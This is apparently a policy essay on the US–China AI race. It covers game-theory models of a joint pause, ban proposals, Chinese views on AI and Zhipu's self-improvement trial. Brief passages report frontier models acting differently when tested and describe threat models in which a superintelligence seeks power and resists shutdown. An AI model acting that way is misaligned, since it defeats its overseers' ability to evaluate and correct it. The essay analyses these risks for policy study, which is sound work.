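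Leverage helps only if there is a deal the weaker side would accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. He still thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, but in order to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat can work only if Beijing believes that its own restraint would bring relief from the restrictions.

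Amodei's reasons for the controls make such a promise hard to believe. He wants to keep chips from authoritarian governments because they could use AI for repression and conquest, and an agreement on safety would not remove that concern. The coalition of democracies he proposed in June could in principle grow to include the whole world, but its members would have to reject AI-powered repression. China's leaders would probably take that condition as a demand to change how they govern.

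So far, the US government has been more willing to restrict China than its own companies. The November export rule restricted the remote access to foreign data centres that Anthropic had complained about in May, but the administration still lets American developers improve their models as fast as they like. Chinese officials who suspect that talk of safety is a cover for containment have therefore seen export controls but no American slowdown that might ease their suspicion.

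## The case for a joint pause by the United States and China

Amodei's plan would keep China behind, which gives Beijing little reason to restrain its own developers. If the two countries paused together, neither could use the other's caution to overtake it. Critics often accept that a joint pause would be better for the world, but object that each country would still do better for itself by racing, whatever the other did. Supporters reply that racing may not be in either country's interest, because a race is so dangerous even for the winner.

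### The dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the race might set off a war, or people might lose control of AI. The first danger exists because at most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it would be the United States.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capability is also much harder for spies to measure than numbers of planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A country might also attack because it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about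 this route, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

Loss of control has no real equivalent in earlier arms races. Developers reward an AI system for its behaviour in training, but they largely don't know why it behaves that way, and many goals could produce the same good behaviour. Current frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A superintelligence with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race increases this danger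 because it leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy.

If either the United States or China lost control of a superintelligence, both would suffer. Winning the race would not protect the United States from its own AI, and an American accident would harm China as much as a Chinese one. Expecting to win is therefore a weaker reason to race than it would be in an ordinary arms race. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. He says a country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode on it, but thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

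Each country therefore has a selfish interest in the other's safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They likewise recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem. But they don't clearly endorse a pause, and they doubt that restrictions could hold in the long run, since better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

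### A problem of trust

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used it to show how competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. In the paper's model, each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

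The winner of a safe race gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ at 1, two bitter enemies choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five bitter enemies, the chance is 80 percent. If the two enemies halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. If they remain bitter enemies but learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. This is a problem for a joint pause, since inspectors who check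 whether a country has stopped may also learn how far its AI has advanced.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that disaster could be no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, gave more weight to the dangers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. In that case, they wrote, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, and a system that could defeat great powers would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Progress fast enough to make a lead decisive would also leave developers very little time to work out how to control the AI. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory meant to defend democracy might end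 it in the United States.

For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer that both stop. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 rather than 2), and to race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0).

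Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers in this example, which weakens it. Winning alone is worth only 2 because they judged victory to be nearly as dangerous as a race. They also show how easily trust could fail. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent risk of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it.

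### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma should depend on how much they stand to gain and lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out this relationship mathematically. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics.

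There are two countries in the model, a leader and a follower, and each must race or pause. A racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. One that pauses takes every precaution, at the price of moving more slowly. It can still win, so "pausing" here means something closer to developing slowly and carefully than to stopping for good. The best choice depends on four variables:

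- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage. If both countries make the same choice, a larger gap makes the leader more likely to win.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser ends up as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. Both countries pay it, whoever built the AI, and it can be greater than 1.
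- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When it is high, a head start or a cut corner does less to improve a country's chances.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Let *P* be a country's own chance of winning in that case, *s* the safety level of a racer (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ the boost from racing. A country does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

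*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

It does best to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Both thresholds are higher for a country with a small chance of winning, because cutting corners helps it most. Putting the leader's thresholds together with the follower's gives four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

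| World | What the countries do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to do what the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader fears catastrophe, but the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it |

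For two evenly matched countries with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas predict Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

If one country's lead is so large that it would win nine times out of ten, Trust no longer occurs. Both countries race when *C* is below about 1, and both pause when it is above about 3.7. Between those values, the result is Subversion, in which America would be right to pause for its own sake and China would be right to take advantage. Johnson and Zuckerberg fear something like this when they warn that a slowdown would make America lose its lead.

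### A simplified example

A simpler game shows why a joint pause can be stable and still fail to happen. Its numbers are an illustration and not Roussel and colleagues' calibration. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If either country races, both face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each wins half the time if they make the same choice, but a country that races against a pausing rival wins 80 percent of the time. A country can then expect these payoffs:

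| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.17 − 0.15*C* |
| It races | 0.68 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

The 0.68 is an 80 percent chance of winning multiplied by an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. A joint pause is worth 0.5 to each side. If *C* is 1, racing while the rival pauses is worth 0.53, so both sides are tempted to cheat. If *C* is 2, it is worth only 0.38, and neither side gains by breaking the pause. The two options are worth the same when *C* is 1.2.

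However, mutual racing is stable at any value of *C*. A country that stops while its rival carries on cuts its own chance of winning and still faces the same 15 percent risk. Two governments that both want a pause could therefore go on racing, each waiting for the other to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk comes only from the winner, so a careful country that still wins prevents the catastrophe. A sufficiently high *C* can therefore make it sensible to pause alone in their model, but never in this one.

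How sure a country needs to be that its rival will pause depends on *C*. If it puts *C* at 2, it should pause only if it is at least 68 percent sure. If it puts *C* at 10, 16 percent is enough.

### Proposals for a ban or a pause

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates. Such different people could agree on the statement partly because it is short and leaves out difficult details. It does not name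 any country, describe how the ban would be enforced or specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, offers draft treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's models. MIRI expects the halt might have to last decades.

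Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the headline suggests, a broad definition of those traits could cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. An American law cannot stop laboratories in China, so without a Chinese counterpart to the bill, the United States would pause alone.

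The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Kokotajlo. It is a story about what the group thinks governments should do. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029. They stop advancing AI in 2035, when it has become as capable as the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

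From 2029 to 2035, AI development slows but does not pause. The two governments set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models, but in data centres that both countries can inspect. Kokotajlo wants the companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for dangers and other companies and countries can catch up. If the deal collapses, he wants the parties to destroy any data centres built since it was made, because otherwise they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

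During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside secure data centres, monitored by people and by AI from other companies and countries. Life would still change quickly. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend from an AI-driven boom. In 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and some other matters, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Many people would see this as the loss of control that a pause is supposed to prevent.

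*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why China might accept the plan. China's leaders would share many of America's worries about AI, and since they are losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position. But American leaders would have to give up the lead that Amodei wants to lengthen, and they would do so only if they valued the extra safety more.

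The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent even if it did. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### What leaders would have to believe

In the simplified example, *C* = 1.2 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is a fifth larger than the drop from victory to defeat. That seems a low bar if catastrophe means human extinction, but leaders who equate defeat with the end of their nation may see little difference between the two. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The Lowy Institute's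 *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that states in a winner-takes-all contest may see losing sovereignty as worse than catastrophe. If they do, *C* is negative and no pause in this example can hold.

Leaders also have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. If they put the risk from racing at 5 percent instead of 15, a joint pause is stable only if *C* exceeds 5.2. At 37.5 percent or more, the pause is stable even if catastrophe is no worse than defeat. Expert estimates differ too widely to resolve the question. Gan's model uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which is five times the 15 percent in Roussel and colleagues' model.

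A joint pause would work only if both governments were worried about AI. Suppose America puts *C* at 5 and China puts it at 0.5. China would get 0.5 from a joint pause but about 0.6 from racing while America paused, so it would race. American leaders who understood this would race too, however much they feared the result. Both could also race if each put *C* at 5 but believed that the other put it at 0.5. To prevent this, each would have to show the other that it was afraid, but a rival could easily mistake a public warning about AI for a trick to slow it down.

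Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans wanted proof of safety before anyone built superintelligence, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. But much of this evidence measures how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas *C* measures how bad it would be. The evidence also comes mainly from Western countries and is little help in judging what Xi Jinping believes. The Trump administration has since turned against regulation. The researchers themselves write in *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, that whether the conditions for a pause exist today is "a separate question".

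They also acknowledge that real countries are not single, rational players. An American president has an election to think about within four years, and the benefits of a pause might come long after that. A government could believe that *C* was very high and still choose the policy that helped it at the next election.

Governments could make a pause easier by changing the payoffs. Plan A would give every country access to the resulting AI and a share of the wealth, which would lower *W*. If the loser in the simplified example received 0.5 instead of nothing, the tipping point would fall from 1.2 to 0.1. This effect depends on the loser trusting the winner to keep its promise once the winner no longer needs a deal.

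Since mutual racing is also stable, one country still has to move first. Katzke and Futerman suggest that each country promise to hold back if the other does, with inspections to expose cheating. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down if American companies did. If he is right, the 80 percent in the example is too high. A country racing without a leader to copy might win only 60 percent of the time, and then almost any *C* above zero would keep a joint pause stable.

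## How China's government and companies see the contest

A joint pause would require the Chinese government to fear AI enough to give up its chance of winning. That is hard to judge from abroad, partly because several groups speak for China. Party leaders set the direction in speeches and plans, ministries write the rules and answer foreign journalists, companies choose which models to train, and scientists advise all of them. The American journalist Derek Thompson often met people in the AI industry who defended American strategy by predicting what China would do, even though they said they were not experts on China. For *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he interviewed a dozen people who study the subject, and even they disagreed about how seriously Chinese companies take the idea of human-level AI.

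### AI as a tool for industry

China's government sees AI as a general-purpose technology whose value lies in what factories, hospitals and laboratories do with it. In 2017 the cabinet published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI Plus initiative, which followed in August 2025, set targets for adoption rather than capability. The cabinet wants smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

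China's current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) continues in the same direction. Yang (2026), in *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?*, quotes its instruction to "deepen and expand" AI Plus by drawing on the country's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many settings for using AI. The plan also prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world.

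Yang's June essay in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Communist Party theory journal, is a good guide to how a loyal scholar explains the policy. He writes that AI is a tool of production in the Marxist sense, with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own, and not a mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He thinks both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic mistakes. He says China's advantages include abundant electricity and millions of manufacturers on which to test AI, while its main weaknesses are a shortage of high-end training chips and a habit of improving on other people's ideas instead of coming up with new ones. He sees some good in foreign restrictions because they may force China to stop imitating the Western method of using ever more chips and power.

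Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that Xi Jinping expects AI to help a huge number of industries and that Chinese leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. In Sheehan's account, Americans look at each new result or accident and ask whether it means they are closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks. China's leaders look at the same events without already assuming that AI is heading toward AGI, though if Sheehan is right, they could still come to that conclusion later.

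Plans like these are good evidence of where public money will go and what local officials will try to deliver. They are much weaker evidence of what Xi would do if he came to believe that superintelligence was two years away, and they would probably omit any secret programme. An interest in using AI in factories is also compatible with an interest in frontier AI, since better models are usually more useful in factories too.

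### Who is racing whom

Chinese officials prefer to describe AI as a shared project. *Let AI Keep Improving Human Well-Being and Advancing Civilisation* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, repeats Xi's line that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times say the American debate about AI is really about containing China. Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) accuses "individual countries" of treating AI as a national security matter and a geopolitical tool, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan says this widens the gap between rich and poor countries and destroys the trust needed for cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

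The complaint has some basis, since American controls are meant to hold China back and Amodei openly supports that aim. But China is competing too. Its 2017 plan, published five years before the chip controls, called AI a new focus of international competition, and China intends to lead the world by 2030. Although Beijing rejects the idea of a winner-takes-all race for supremacy, it has never said it would accept coming second.

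Nicholas Bequelin argues in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that the Party remembers science and technology as what rescued China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. It also needs to keep control of a vast society that is changing fast. He thinks these concerns make China's relationship with AI different from America's, and that the constant talk of an AI "race" hides how different it is. The history may also explain why the controls cause such resentment, since a government that remembers it is likely to see a foreign attempt to keep it technologically weak as more than a trade dispute.

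### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress about Chinese efficiency and chip smuggling, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies are mostly "playing a different game". They build advanced models but talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Alibaba, for example, stores the numbers inside its models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need. Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding to cities around the world, and robotics firms are racing to produce thousands of humanoid robots. Chan attributes this partly to policy and partly to Chinese companies' inability to match American spending on compute. Rendall and colleagues likewise thought that China did not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

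Chan's second reason makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a company that prefers small, cheap models behaves much like one that would build an enormous model if it could buy the chips. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, similarly suggests that each country may be predicting a future that suits it. Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging gradually from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans tend to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside software. China has strong manufacturing and few advanced chips, and America has the reverse.

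Chan names Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions. Wu has gone the furthest in public. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, he said that AGI was only the starting point and that superintelligence was the final goal. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts independently to help them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it would benefit from a future that requires immense amounts of it.

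DeepSeek also says its goal is AGI. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other laboratories discuss self-improving AI on calls with investors. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking this so seriously. He adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then borrow the solutions. If so, they have little reason to slow down for safety, but they would probably welcome any safety research the Americans published.

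### Zhipu and self-improving models

The most concrete evidence comes from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. In July, its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to staff that the company was betting on long tasks, fully autonomous systems of agents and "self-evolving" AI, according to 36Kr's *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie's Internal Letter* (2026). On 12 September, the day Amodei called for a slowdown, Zhipu raised about HK$39.3 billion. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it would spend about 60 percent (roughly US$3 billion) on its next model, a "fully self-training" system, and computing power for both. QbitAI's *Zhipu Gives an Early Look at GLM-6.0* reports that Zhipu defined self-training in the notice as a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each model trains in an environment the previous one built.

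The loop has three parts. First, models produce their own training data by playing against one another. They check it with rules, test runs and reviews by other models, while people inspect samples. Second, agents turn real jobs into exercises by attempting each one, writing a program to grade the answer and checking that a solution exists. Third, models improve the software that trains and runs them.

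Tang described a trial of this last part on 17 September. Over two weeks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 models rewrote much of the software that lets a model answer users on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Lü (2026), in *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie: The Smallest Loop of Recursive Self-Improvement Has Appeared*, reports that the system could then handle 3.2 times as much work, and that an AI agent had done most of the engineering. The agent could write competent code but often could not tell why performance had dropped, so Zhipu's engineers gave it quick, lightweight tests for each small part of the system. This helped it find, for example, a fault that was wasting over 30 percent of the time on data transfers, and cut the loss to less than 1 percent.

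Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, though "the smallest loop" now existed. People set the goals and reviewed every risky change, according to Ifeng's *Tang Jie Posts: Zhipu Has Achieved the Smallest Loop of RSI* (2026). His caution seems justified, because the trial made a model cheaper to run but no more intelligent, and the software for Chinese chips was so immature that large gains were probably easy to find. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier, which a single round of repairs can't show. By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it created new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026).

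Zhipu's notice to the stock exchange is better evidence of its plans than an interview, because regulators and shareholders can compare it with what the company later spends. Still, a company raising money has a strong incentive to make its plans sound exciting. The $3 billion is a large sum for Zhipu but modest by American standards. If Zhipu spends it by mid-2028, as it promises in the notice for all the money raised, it will spend about $1.7 billion a year, less than a fifth of Anthropic's total spending in 2025.

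Other companies treat self-improvement as fairly ordinary. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post tentatively suggests that Chinese companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and that this affects how they think about the danger. Someone who expects AI to become about as good as a skilled engineer will worry less about losing control of it than someone who expects it to become vastly better.

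Several leading Chinese companies want AGI, and at least one says it wants superintelligence. There is much less evidence that the state has adopted either goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, said China should pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but that phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists.

The companies' ambitions don't bind the government, either. In July, Tang argued for keeping frontier AI open to all while Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to China's best open models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). The Party has overruled powerful technology companies before. In 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The claim that China will keep going whatever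 America does may therefore be true of Zhipu and Alibaba as long as the government lets them, and the government would have to sign any agreement to slow down.

### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an article by Qing Yuan on global AI governance. Much of it is familiar, including the criticism of export controls. But in a paragraph on cross-border risks, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

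According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post mentions two reasons for caution. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is a slightly different phrase, *zhineng baozha*. The stronger reading still seems right, because the sentence is about AI acquiring goals of its own, and earlier in the article Qing Yuan describes advanced agents that continually evolve and whose limits existing tests can't predict.

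The warning also differs sharply from Yang's essay in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, which has the same publisher. In June, Yang told readers that AI had no independent mind and that they should stop treating it as a kind of being. Five months later, *Qiushi* published a warning that AI might come to want things people did not. The leadership may have changed its mind in between, but it is just as likely that it has no settled view and editors can print both. The editors at least stood by the November text, and on the 27th the journal's website reran the passage about survival in Qiushi Online's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

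The idea had appeared in China by 2024, when a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that listed the risks of systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to seize control from people. The same year, Chinese scientists including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Zhipu's trial would probably meet that standard, since engineers reviewed the risky changes, but a fully automated version might not. In January 2026, the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*).

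Chinese scientists' views are worth following because some of their ideas later become policy, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues. The paper uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the thinkers who influence Chinese policy. But a scientist's signature on an international statement doesn't commit the government to anything, and the researchers who speak to foreigners may be more worried about AI than those who don't.

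The alarm in Qing Yuan's article suggests that the danger of AI has become a respectable subject in the Party, but the article does not call for a joint pause or any other slowdown. It recommends better monitoring, emergency response plans and red lines, and says AI must always remain under human control. It also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would have them begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, though this would do little about an AI with its own goals.

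This fits what journalists found in September. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). CNA's version of the report (2026) adds that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A government with these views might accept strict rules on what AI may say or do but see no need to limit how capable it becomes.

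### Beijing's reply to Amodei

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked about it at the Chinese foreign ministry's regular briefing. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and were in nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He added that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Serves No One's Interests* by Wu and Cao (2026), he objected to spreading "threat narratives", a term that could cover warnings about both AI and China.

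Reports differ on which ministry replied. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also names the foreign ministry. Stan attributes the sharper remark about American "technological hegemony" to the commerce ministry, crediting Global Times. Both ministries may have commented, but the foreign ministry's reply is much better documented.

Global Times then made the argument at greater length in its report of 14 September, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The report quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who called Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless". According to Stan, Xiang also saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while cutting off its chip supply. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

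Two days later, the newspaper extended the criticism to Amodei's American opponents. Its experts told Qi that the companies' calls to "slow down" and the politicians' "no moratorium" position both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet won them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, said Americans assume other countries would treat them the way they treat other countries.

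This is partly right. Amodei, Bessent and Johnson all want America to stay ahead of China, and they disagree mainly about how. Ma's prediction has not yet failed either, since the companies have promised more than they have given up. But the two American positions would affect American companies very differently, because Amodei wants limits on how fast they may improve their models and the White House does not. The argument that these proposals are disguised containment also fails for those that call for a joint pause. MIRI's draft treaty would bind OpenAI as tightly as Alibaba, and the United States would lose its lead under Plan A.

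Neither the spokesman nor the newspaper is a good guide to what Xi thinks in private. Guo was giving the approved answer to that day's question, and diplomats often choose answers that commit the government to nothing. Global Times selects its experts and writes its English edition for foreigners, so it mainly shows which arguments the authorities are happy for them to hear. Guo did not say that China would refuse to slow down, and he did not have to, because nobody in the American government had proposed it. He was responding to a private company's chief executive who wanted China to slow down eventually and to lose its access to advanced chips now. Beijing might respond differently to a government that offered equal restraint on both sides, which no American administration has done so far.

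## European answers: build, adopt, or join with other middle powers

Europeans would have to live with the results of an AI race between the United States and China, or of a deal to end it, but they have little influence over either. Many European politicians and researchers therefore want an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Some want Europe to build its own frontier models. Others would rather make better use of foreign ones, or join forces with countries in the same position.

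A US government order in June 2026 showed how exposed these countries are. It required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

### Building under European control

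The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued for it partly as insurance against dependence on foreign AI. They wrote that losing access to advanced AI in this century would be like losing electricity in the last one. Even without a cut-off, foreign suppliers might raise their prices once European companies depended on them. Governments that worried about Huawei's equipment in their 5G networks would have similar reasons to worry about a foreign model in the electricity grid.

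They also wanted the laboratory to do research that companies neglect. In their view, American developers were too busy racing one another to make AI trustworthy. Regulation could not solve this alone, because a dangerous model can harm Europeans even if nobody sells it in Europe. A public laboratory could try several approaches at once, keep its most sensitive work under tight security and admit partners from outside the EU.

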